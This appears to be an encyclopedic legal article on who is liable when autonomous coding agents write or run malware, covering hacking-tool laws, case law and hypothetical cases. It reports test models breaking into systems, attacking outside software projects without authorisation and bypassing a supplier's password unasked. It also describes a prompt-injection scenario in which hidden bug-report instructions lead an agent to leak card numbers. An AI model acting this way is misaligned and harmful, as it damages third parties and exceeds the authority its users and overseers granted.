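# Liability for malware produced by autonomous coding agents

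## Coding agents, malware and the parties who could be liable

Liability for malware produced by autonomous coding agents concerns who is legally responsible when an artificial intelligence (AI) system writes, and often runs, software that harms someone else's computer. Malware is software made or used to damage, enter or spy on a computer without its owner's permission. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Until recently, people wrote and released malware themselves, and Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

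Events in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed intrusions by models they were testing, beginning with OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. By October, lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to proceed against such companies under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States federal law against computer intrusion, through the Federal Trade Commission, or under a new federal statute. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, writes that existing law may give no clear answer.

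### From a task to working code

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. A language model on its own only produces text, but tools let it open and edit files, run programs and issue commands to the operating system.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a web shop that charges tax twice. The agent's software sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the task and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with a request, perhaps to open the file that calculates tax. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record. Next the model requests an edit, then a run of the shop's tests. If any tests fail, the software sends the error messages back to the model, which tries a different edit. *Understanding the Architecture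 of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same cycle in a research prototype. There, the cycle stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the cycle reaches a fixed limit on steps. The user then gets a closing message, but the main product is often the code the agent has written or changed on the user's machine, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains.

Course slides from UT Austin divide each step a coding agent takes among three layers of software. The model chooses the next action, a program around it (the "harness") checks the action against its policy and routes it to a tool, and the operating system executes it with ordinary permissions. Different companies may control these layers, and a harmful command could be stopped at any of them. The harness can ask the user to approve commands before they run, though users who want more autonomy can turn this off. The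 agent has whatever access its user or an automated process gives it, so an agent running under a system administrator's account can change whatever the administrator can. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) treats this access as central to the risk.

### Why permission matters

When a bank commissions a penetration test to find weaknesses before criminals do, the testers routinely run a program that tries ten thousand common passwords against its login page. Running the same program without the bank's consent is a crime. Consent matters under the CFAA because the statute's central offences concern access or damage without authorisation. Permission is given in a contract or an email, not in the code, and a coding agent often has to rely on the user's claim to have it.

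### What agents could do at the end of 2026

The leading agents can now carry out an intrusion from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and its fastest run took a little over five hours. Eight months earlier, the leading model was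 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished an easier, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. An agent that can do this does not need existing malware.

AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards disabled. Safeguards here means anything that makes an agent less likely to cause harm, such as refusals, monitoring, identity checks, access limits and isolation. The results therefore measure what the models can do, and members of the public should be able to do less with them through OpenAI's service. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits: no security staff watched the network, its software lacked recent patches, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A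 well-staffed company would be a harder target. AISI still considers that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI reserves that rating for a model that can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The rating would be awkward for OpenAI in a lawsuit because it is a record of what the company knew about the models when it released them.

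### Developer, deployer, user and victim

Disputes of this kind involve four parties. The developer trains the model or builds the agent and supplies it to others. The deployer is a business that runs an agent in its own operations or offers it to its customers. The user gives the agent its task. The victim suffers the harm, and often has had no dealings with the other three.

One company can hold several of these roles. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had developed the model, was running it and had set it the task, so nobody had to work out which of three parties was responsible. Responsibility will be harder to assign in ordinary commerce, where a law firm's clerk (the user) may give a task to an agent that the firm (the deployer) runs on a model from a company on another continent (the developer).

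### Five cases

The views on liability come apart once the facts are specific, and five cases cover most of the ground.

In Case 1, the user deliberately requests malware. A man with a grudge asks an agent for a program that will encrypt a dental practice's patient files, runs it, and demands money for the key. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real attacks.

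In case 2, a security consultant asks a coding agent for a program that tests staff passwords across a client's network, with the client's written consent. Some months later, a former colleague takes a copy and uses it to break into a hospital's computer systems.

In Case 3, which involves no criminal, a software company tells its agent to make a failing update work. The update needs a file on a supplier's password-protected server. The agent writes code that bypasses the password and copies the file, although nobody asked for or wanted this.

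Test results differ on how often agents do such things. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which the model was asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, with every action simulated and OpenAI's blocking filters off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that in 29.2% of runs the model went on to attack outside software projects by inserting malicious code into them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports nearly the opposite. On the company's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The scenarios differed, and AISI warns that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved as it did because it recognised a simulation. None of these figures measures how often agents do this in real use. In the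 ten AISI scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, stating more plainly that everything unlisted was off limits cut full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Whoever sets the task can therefore prevent many of these attacks by wording it carefully, but the developer or deployer still has to catch the rest.

In Case 4, an online retailer runs an agent that reads customers' bug reports and repairs the website. An outsider hides instructions in a bug report, a technique called prompt injection. The agent follows the instructions as if they were part of its task and writes a small program that sends other customers' card numbers to a stranger.

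Case 5 concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A user downloads one, retrains it until it refuses nothing, and has it write a program that spies on his former partner's phone. The developer cannot monitor him, ban him or withdraw the model, because he holds his own copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open-weight model of similar skill would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not show whether open models will match the larger jumps closed models have made since April.

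### Criminal, civil and regulatory liability

Liability can be criminal, civil or regulatory. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks a prison sentence or a fine. In a civil case, the victim sues for damages (money to compensate for the loss) and needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Most civil claims over malware fall under tort, the law of wrongs between people who may have no contract with each other. In a regulatory case, a public agency that enforces rules on an industry can fine a company or order it to change its practices, sometimes before anyone has suffered harm. The fine does not necessarily go to a victim.

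The same event can lead to all three. If the dental practice in case 1 loses its files, prosecutors may charge the man who ran the program, the practice may sue him and perhaps the developer, and a regulator may examine whether the developer kept its promises about safeguards. In case 3, some of the legal experts in Tucker's account think lawsuits are possible but that a prosecutor would face an extremely high burden, because the agents acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack.

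### Intent, recklessness, negligence and strict liability

That burden comes from the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove. A person who tells an agent to wipe a competitor's server intends the damage. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. An engineer who has twice seen an agent attack outside systems and still turns off the monitoring to save time is reckless. Negligence requires no such awareness. An engineer who never thought to check whether a test network was sealed off from the internet is negligent if a reasonable engineer would have checked. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took every reasonable care.

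The CFAA grades some of its offences along this scale. It punishes most heavily knowingly sending out code with the intent to cause damage. It punishes less heavily intentionally breaking into a computer and recklessly causing damage, and less heavily still breaking in intentionally and causing damage without any fault as to the damage. All three offences require a knowing or intentional act, and in case 3 it is hard to find a human who performed one.

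Civil law leaves more room for liability. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker the comparison of a tiger owner who doesn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knows that it could, and still puts no lock on the cage. Nelson's example describes carelessness, but under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage had a good lock. The comparison may therefore support stricter liability than he meant. Much of the disagreement over developer liability is about whether AI developers should be liable only when they are careless or, like the tiger's keeper, regardless of how careful they were.

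### Two kinds of causation

A claimant must also connect the defendant's conduct to the harm. Courts usually assess this in two steps, first asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the man in case 1 could have bought equivalent ransomware from a criminal forum the same afternoon, the developer will argue that its agent made no difference. This argument is strongest for simple malware and weaker for an intrusion that few human experts could carry out, though it will grow stronger for such intrusions if open-weight models become as capable.

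The other step, which lawyers call proximate cause, is to decide whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that sort. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that language models make this test hard to apply, because a developer cannot predict which error a model will make on a new input, and a user cannot predict the steps by which an agent will pursue a loosely worded task. Some scholars answer that courts should describe the harm more generally, so that misbehaviour by agents as a class is foreseeable even if the particular incident was not. Yao accepts that this supports finding that somebody owed a duty of care, but thinks it does little to divide the blame among several defendants. The scholars seem to be right that the general kind of harm is foreseeable, at least for recent models. Since AISI published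 its simulations in September 2026, a developer can hardly claim to be surprised that an agent sometimes attacks systems outside its task, even if no one could have predicted the exact command it would send.

Courts sometimes hold that a third person's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the victim's harm, though generally not where the risk of that very crime is what made the conduct careless. Developers can raise this argument in cases 1, 2, 4 and 5, but not in case 3.

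### Why the agent itself cannot be liable

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings qualify, and legislatures have extended the status to companies. A coding agent is not a legal person. It has no money to pay damages, and a court cannot summon or imprison it. Any judgment therefore has to fall on a human being or an organisation.

According to Yao, a California law known as AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomous operation alone as a defence. The law does not decide which of them is liable, so a developer and a user can still each argue that the other was to blame.

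Yao complains that the debate over AI has neglected the ways courts divide a loss. Under comparative fault, a jury might assign 80 per cent of the blame for the attack on the dental practice to the man who ordered it and 20 per cent to the developer. Where joint and several liability also applies, the practice can collect the full amount from either of them, so the developer could end up paying all of it if the user has no money or has left the country.

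## The view that the person who asks for malware is liable

On this view, the law should punish whoever chose to commit the crime, and should punish a tool's maker only if the maker also intended a crime. The man in case 1 decided to extort money from a dental practice, and the company that built the agent had never heard of him. The same reasoning in civil law implies that he, rather than the company, should pay for the damage.

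The argument for this view is that the person who asks for an attack program usually knows whether he has permission to run it, and permission decides whether running it is lawful, as with the bank's penetration test. A law based on the requester's purpose therefore falls on someone who cannot easily plead ignorance. A law against the program itself would burden security staff, who need attack software to test their defences, more than criminals, who can get it from a country that does not enforce the ban. Prison would also be an unfairly harsh penalty for someone who published a useful program and could not have known what a stranger would do with it. Most legislators who have faced this choice since 2001 have made purpose or knowledge part of their hacking-tool offences.

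### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints the treaty that states signed in Budapest in 2001, together with its drafters' explanations. Article 6 obliges member states to criminalise producing, selling, importing or distributing a hacking tool, obtaining one for use, or making one available in some other way. The tool must be a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. The article also covers passwords and access codes. The defendant must have acted intentionally and "without right", and must have intended that someone use the tool for one of those offences. Possession with the same intent is also an offence, although a state may require that the person hold several such items.

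The word "primarily" was a compromise. The drafters first considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove that a tool had been made only for that purpose. They also rejected covering every tool and letting guilt depend on intent alone. They expected the compromise to exclude most dual-use software, which serves both lawful security work and crime. They explained that the intent must be direct, so the article does not cover a seller who merely knows that some buyers will misuse a product.

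Article 6 also exempts someone who makes or holds a tool for a purpose other than crime, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". This exemption protects the consultant in case 2, who had her client's written consent.

The article distinguishes a coding agent from the programs it writes. A general coding agent is not designed primarily for crime, but a program that encrypts a dentist's files and displays a ransom demand is. The offence can therefore cover the program and the person who asked for it without covering the agent or its developer.

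States may opt out of most of Article 6, but not of the ban on selling or distributing passwords. When the United States ratified the treaty in 2006, it opted out for tools designed to damage data or disrupt systems, which include much of what people call malware. American prosecutors therefore have to prosecute people who write such tools on other grounds.

### Britain: "likely to be used"

Britain's offence is broader. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to any "article", including any program or electronic data, whether or not it was designed mainly for crime. It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer an article intending it to be used for unauthorised access to, or impairment of, a computer, and also to obtain one for such use. It is also an offence to supply or offer an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in one of these crimes, even if the supplier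 would prefer that it wasn't. The maximum sentence is two years.

Read literally, this could threaten the publisher of almost any popular security tool, since some user will probably misuse it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, narrows the offence in practice. Prosecutors must prove belief, not just suspicion. To judge what was "likely", they look at what the program does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. A programmer who circulated a tool to a vetted list of security professionals is in a better position than one who posted it openly. Prosecutors also ask whether the tool was developed solely for computer crime, is sold through legitimate channels, and has many lawful users.

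The answers to all of these questions favour a mainstream coding agent. But this protection comes from guidance that prosecutors can rewrite, whereas the treaty's definition of the offence includes the word "primarily".

### Germany: a purpose that shows

Germany added section 202c to its Criminal Code in 2007 to carry out the treaty. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or passing on a program whose purpose is to commit that crime. The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison and is now two, according to the current text in lexmea's *§ 202c StGB*. Security professionals worried about the word "purpose", because a network's administrator and an intruder can use the same scanner. The director of a penetration-testing firm, a Berlin professor of computing and a Linux user all complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

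The Bundesverfassungsgericht, in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), rejected the complaints as inadmissible because it held that the offence did not cover what the three were doing. Someone must have developed or modified the program with the intention of using it for these offences, and that intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising plainly aimed at illegal use. A program's being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. The professor gave his students scanning tools and assumed that a few of them misused these, but nothing suggested that the tools' developers had written them for crime.

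The testing firm was a harder case because it also downloaded malware from anonymous hacker forums. The court accepted that such programs could meet the definition, but it found no offence because the firm used them with its clients' consent and so was not preparing a crime. On the preparation element, the court followed the prevailing German view that conditional intent is enough, meaning that the defendant sees a crime as a real possibility and accepts it. That standard is lower than the direct intent the treaty's drafters had in mind.

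The ruling protects testers who have permission, but an uninvited researcher has no consent, even if his motives are good. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German computing society, complains that sections 202a to 202c still prevent outsiders from responsibly reporting weaknesses they find.

### Japan: what ordinary users would expect

Article 168-2 of Japan's Penal Code applies to anyone who, without legitimate grounds, creates or provides a program containing "unauthorized commands" that make a computer act against its user's intention. The defendant must have meant the program to run on someone else's computer. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Acquiring or storing such a program carries up to two years under Article 168-3.

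The leading case concerned Coinhive, a service that let website owners earn money from their visitors' computers. The operator of a music site installed its code in 2017. While people browsed the site, the code used their processors, without telling them, to perform calculations that earned him the cryptocurrency Monero. A trial court acquitted him, but the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision and fined him 100,000 yen.

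The Supreme Court of Japan, in *Judgment concerning a method of determining whether a program code falls under...* (2022), restored the acquittal. The court first asked whether the program did something that ordinary users would not expect, given its name, the accompanying explanations and the way people used it. It found that the program did, since few people then knew that websites could earn money this way. The court then asked whether the program was socially unacceptable, and held that it was not, because the operator had limited how much of each processor the code used, visitors would not have noticed the slowdown, and the effect was about the same as that of ordinary advertising software.

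In Japan, a program can therefore run without a user's knowledge and not be malware. This protects programmers whose code does something minor but underhanded, though it is hard for them to predict whether their code will qualify. Two courts disagreed about whether the same few lines of code were socially acceptable before the Supreme Court settled the matter.

### What American prosecutors must prove

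American federal law has no general offence of writing malware. The CFAA's main offences require an act against a computer. To convict someone of stealing information, prosecutors must prove that he intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded the authorisation he had. Computer fraud requires an intent to defraud, and computer extortion an intent to extort. The man in case 1 committed both the extortion offence and the most serious damage offence, because he ran the program to lock the files. The lesser damage offences have a looser standard, which goes back to the prosecution over the 1988 Morris worm, but they still require intentional access.

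The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA's ban on exceeding authorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a person exceeds authorised access only by reaching files or areas that are off limits to him, not by misusing data he was entitled to open.

Two older doctrines extend these offences to people who supply tools. The federal aiding statute makes anyone who helps commit a crime punishable as if he had committed it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the helper must take some step towards the crime and intend to bring it about, knowing in advance what it involves. Conspiracy requires an agreement. Buyers and sellers rarely put one into words, but a jury can infer it. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug company's conviction for conspiring with a country doctor, whom it had encouraged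 to buy morphine in quantities that no honest practice could use.

### Four men who supplied tools

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. It could record keystrokes, steal passwords and switch on a webcam. He publicly described it as cheap software for administrators, but sold it on Hack Forums, a website popular with amateur hackers. He also ran a licensing service through which another programmer sold a keystroke recorder to some 3,000 people, who used it on about 16,000 computers. Huddleston pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitting that he knew some buyers intended to use NanoCore maliciously. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

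Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold a similar program, LuminosityLink, for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers. He too had claimed that it was for system administrators, but he advertised prominently that it installed itself without notice, spied through cameras and microphones, and prevented anti-malware software from removing it. In his 2018 plea he admitted knowing that some customers would use it on people without their consent. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison for conspiracy and related offences.

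Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, became well known in May 2017 for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Federal agents arrested him that August over his work some years earlier on Kronos, a program that stole banking passwords, which a partner had sold online. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to two charges concerning conspiracy and advertising an illegal interception tool. The judge gave weight to his later work against malware and sentenced him to time served and a year of supervision.

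Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Latvia, helped run Scan4you, a website where malware authors could check whether antivirus programs would detect their work. He supplied no malware himself. Unlike ordinary scanning sites, Scan4you assured its users that it would not pass suspicious files to antivirus companies. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from an American retailer. In 2018, a jury convicted Bondars of conspiracy and of helping to cause computer damage, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

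The incriminating facts in these cases were mostly about customers. Huddleston and Grubbs knew what some of their buyers planned and kept selling. Grubbs also promoted features, such as hiding from the computer's owner, that an administrator working on his own network hardly needs. Scan4you promised secrecy, which was valuable chiefly to people with malware to hide. The programs' technical abilities do not explain the outcomes, because lawful administration software also controls computers remotely, and the Berlin professor's scanners were useful to intruders.

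These cases have limits as precedents. Three of the four men pleaded guilty, so no jury decided in their cases how much a seller must know to be guilty, and Huddleston had insisted before his plea that he was selling a legitimate product. The companies behind mainstream coding agents also differ greatly from all four men. They advertise to ordinary programmers, train their models to refuse requests for malware, and usually know nothing about a particular user's plans. The resemblance is closer if an employee reads a flagged conversation about extorting a dental practice and leaves the account open.

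### Whether a user who writes no code makes the malware

Hacking-tool offences are based on the assumption that a person wrote the program. But when a user types "write something that locks every file and asks for bitcoin", a coding agent writes the program from that one sentence.

The Tokyo District Court decided a similar case in 2024. The defendant, a 25-year-old man from Kawasaki with no background in computing, had questioned several AI chatbots in 2023 without revealing his purpose. He combined their answers into a program designed to encrypt files and demand a ransom. Investigators found no sign that he had used it. The court convicted him of creating a program with unauthorised commands and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years.

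He collected pieces of code and put them together himself, which is more than many users of a coding agent would have to do now. The conviction therefore does not quite settle whether someone who only describes the program and receives it finished has "created" it. Later Japanese cases may not settle it either. In February 2025, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over a program, built with help from ChatGPT, that broke into mobile phone accounts. Japan's family courts hear most cases against minors in private, so the boys' cases are unlikely to produce a detailed public ruling.

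In most countries, it makes little practical difference whether the person who asks for malware is treated as making it or obtaining it. Britain and Germany set the same maximum sentence for making a malicious program and for obtaining one for criminal use, and Article 6 of the Budapest Convention also covers obtaining one for use. Japan sets a maximum of three years for making one and two years for obtaining one. Under the CFAA, the distinction rarely matters because writing the program is not the crime.

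The German Constitutional Court's 2009 decision is hard to apply to a program written by an agent. The court looked to the developer's intentions, as shown outwardly. When an agent writes the program, the only human intention is the user's, and it may appear only in his conversation with the agent. If he asked for an ordinary-looking remote-access tool while planning to spy on someone, neither the tool's design nor any advertising would reveal a criminal purpose. A court might treat the conversation as sufficient outward evidence, but the Constitutional Court did not say so in 2009.

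A user who also has the agent carry out the attack cannot escape liability by arguing that he touched no one else's computer. American law treats a person who wilfully causes an act as if he had done it himself. In Britain, the Crown Prosecution Service explains that the conduct part of the basic hacking offence is complete once the defendant makes any computer, including his own, perform a function intending to gain unauthorised access. Giving an agent instructions appears to meet that test.

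A defendant might cite *DPP v Bignell*, in which two police officers avoided conviction for hacking after asking an operator to look up police records for their private use. The House of Lords later explained that the operator had been authorised to answer such requests. Neither an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers nor its user has comparable authority.

Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes further and proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Prosecutors could then act before the user had any finished malware. But honest people sometimes have reason to bypass a safeguard. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the July break-in, notes that filters on commercial models blocked requests from Hugging Face's own staff for help analysing the attack, because the filters could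 not distinguish a defender from an intruder. The offence would need an exception for authorised work, similar to the one in Article 6, to avoid repeating the difficulty that led the German testing firm to court.

### The June 2026 executive order

American policy now gives priority to prosecuting users. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA, the identity-fraud and wire-fraud statutes and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to illegally enter or damage a computer. One example it gives is "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Section 3, by contrast, offers developers a voluntary arrangement for giving the government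 access to powerful models before release, and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reads section 4 of the order as creating no new criminal liability, though it may signal more prosecutions. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to prioritize, but he cannot remove the requirement that they prove intent.

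Ropes & Gray, another American law firm, sees some risk for ordinary companies too. It advises businesses whose agents interact with other people's systems to check whether a prosecutor could argue that the agent exceeded authorised access, although *Van Buren* complicates such a charge. The lack of intent seems a larger obstacle, because "employing" an agent "to" break in suggests that breaking in was the aim, and the software company in case 3 only wanted its update to work.

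### When no user intended a crime

Case 3 is the main difficulty for this view, because nobody intended the break-in at the supplier. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes the same point about the Hugging Face break-in. Britain's basic hacking offence requires a person who intended to gain unauthorised access, and apparently no one did. The firm sees a possible gap in the law and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause serious harm to other people's computers. In case 4, the outsider who hid instructions in the bug report is a criminal but may never be found, and the retailer running the agent meant no harm.

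The Budapest Convention's rule on company liability does not fill the gap. Article 12 requires states to hold a company liable when poor supervision made a computer crime possible, but only if a human being acting under the company's authority committed the crime for its benefit. The rule therefore does not cover a break-in that an agent carries out by itself.

Some users are less innocent than they first appear. Suppose the engineer in case 3 had twice watched the agent break through a supplier's password, and then told it to finish the job by any means. In Germany, a court could find conditional intent if he expected another break-in and accepted it. A British prosecutor would find it harder to prove the basic hacking offence, which requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, not just recklessness. In either country, the main evidence would be the agent's logs and the wording of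 the task. AISI found that clearer limits on the task sharply reduced full attacks in its simulations, so the absence of any limits might count against him. However, carelessness in drafting a prompt falls well short of intent.

Defenders of this view can reply that case 3 is an accident and that civil law exists to deal with accidents. A driver who brakes too late has to pay for the damage but does not go to prison, and a company whose agent broke into a supplier's server can be treated the same way. This is a good answer to calls for new criminal offences. Criminal punishment for unforeseen behaviour would also discourage companies from reporting it, and the public learned of several of the 2026 intrusions because the developers disclosed them.

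But the reply leaves open the supplier's main question, which is whether the software company, the developer or both must pay. A theory built on criminal intent cannot resolve that. The CFAA is not much help either, because it lets victims sue only someone who has violated it and expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. The supplier would have to rely on contract or ordinary negligence law.

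Krook instead proposes holding users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That would bring some versions of case 3 back into criminal law. It would also abandon the principle that makes this view attractive, since a user could be guilty of a crime he neither wanted nor expected.

### The five cases

In case 1, the man who extorted the dental practice is guilty, even though an agent wrote every line of the program. He should also compensate the practice, although many attackers in his position are never caught. The agent's developer is not an accomplice unless someone there knew of the plan and chose to help.

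The former colleague in case 2 is guilty of breaking into the hospital, but the consultant is not, because she had the program made for testing her client approved and did not give it to the thief. Her position would be weaker, at least in Britain, if she had posted the program on a hacking forum believing that someone there would probably use it for crime.

Nobody in case 3 has committed a crime on the facts given, and the supplier has to seek compensation for its loss under civil law.

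In case 4, the outsider who planted the instructions is the offender, just as if he had sent the card-stealing program himself. The retailer was careless at worst, and the customers whose card numbers he took would have only a civil claim against it.

The user in case 5 is guilty of spying on his former partner's phone. Removing the model's safeguards would be useful evidence that he knew what he was doing, though it is not generally an offence in itself. The developer published a general-purpose model for anyone to use and knew nothing about him, so on this view it bears no responsibility for what he did with his copy.

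## The view that suppliers of general-purpose tools are liable only for knowing help

A victim who cannot find the user, or finds that the user has no money, will next seek compensation from the company that supplied the agent. Lawyers call responsibility for someone else's wrong "secondary liability". On this view, the supplier of a general-purpose tool should bear it only if the supplier encouraged the wrong or knowingly helped commit it.

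Any company with millions of customers knows that a few of them are criminals. If that knowledge were enough to make it liable, the company would in effect be insuring the public against harm caused by its customers. It might respond by raising prices, turning away people it could not vet, or withdrawing the product, and lawful users would bear most of the burden. Another argument concerns blame. A hardware shop does nothing wrong by selling a crowbar to a stranger who turns out to be a burglar.

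American law gives this view a good deal of support. The Supreme Court sided with the supplier in four of five leading cases between 1984 and 2026. But three of the cases were about copyright and none concerned hacking, so they bear only indirectly on malware claims.

### Video recorders and file sharing

Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder, in the 1970s. Universal and Disney sued Sony because some owners used it to tape the studios' films and programmes, but they sought nothing from the owners. In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It borrowed a principle from patent law that selling an ordinary article of commerce is not wrongful just because some buyers will use it to infringe. The Court said the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax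 met this test because most owners recorded broadcasts to watch once later, which the Court considered lawful.

The Court was partly concerned that a ruling against Sony would give Universal and Disney control over a machine that other broadcasters and their viewers wanted. The two studios owned well under 10% of television programming, and the big sports leagues had testified that they did not mind home taping.

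Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician hired by the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The companies had no central server and could not see who was copying what, and the lower courts ruled for them, relying on *Sony*. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses.

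The evidence of that object was unusually direct. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, both companies tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the record industry had sued. One StreamCast executive wrote that the goal was to get sued, because a lawsuit would bring publicity. Both companies helped users who asked how to play pirated films. Neither tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased. The Court treated the lack of filters as supporting evidence, but said it would not have been enough by itself. On similar reasoning, a developer that promoted its coding agent as a way to break into other people's phones would face liability even if nearly all its customers used it to build websites.

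### Platforms, guns and internet access

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms.

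In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that platforms had aided and abetted ISIS. The official summary on Justia describes aiding and abetting as conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The platforms had treated ISIS like any other user, and their recommendation systems matched all kinds of content to whoever seemed likely to view it. At most, the companies had failed to remove ISIS, and the family could not identify any duty to remove customers found to be using a service for illegal ends. The Court feared that ruling otherwise would make a communications company liable for every crime it knew about and did not stop.

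Mexico made a similar argument against seven American gun manufacturers. It alleged that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to people who supplied the drug cartels. The Court unanimously dismissed this suit as well, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Justice Kagan explained that aiding usually means helping with a specific wrongful act (her opinion is quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). A claimant who alleges help with a whole category of crime has to show participation that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act, or doing routine business that occasionally happens to help a criminal, will rarely be enough.

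Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the mail-order drug company in *Direct Sales*. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one country doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, gave him special discounts on his largest orders, and continued after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The gun makers sold to independent distributors on equal terms, and Mexico had not identified any rogue dealers. The Court accepted that the gun makers could have done more to find such dealers.

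A 2005 statute also shields the gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, including ordinary negligence claims, so Mexico had to prove something close to complicity. Congress has passed no such statute for coding agents, so a developer that defeats a claim of aiding an extortionist may still face a negligence claim.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, is the ruling most favourable to suppliers. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices of piracy on particular connections. Cox warned and suspended subscribers but disconnected only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

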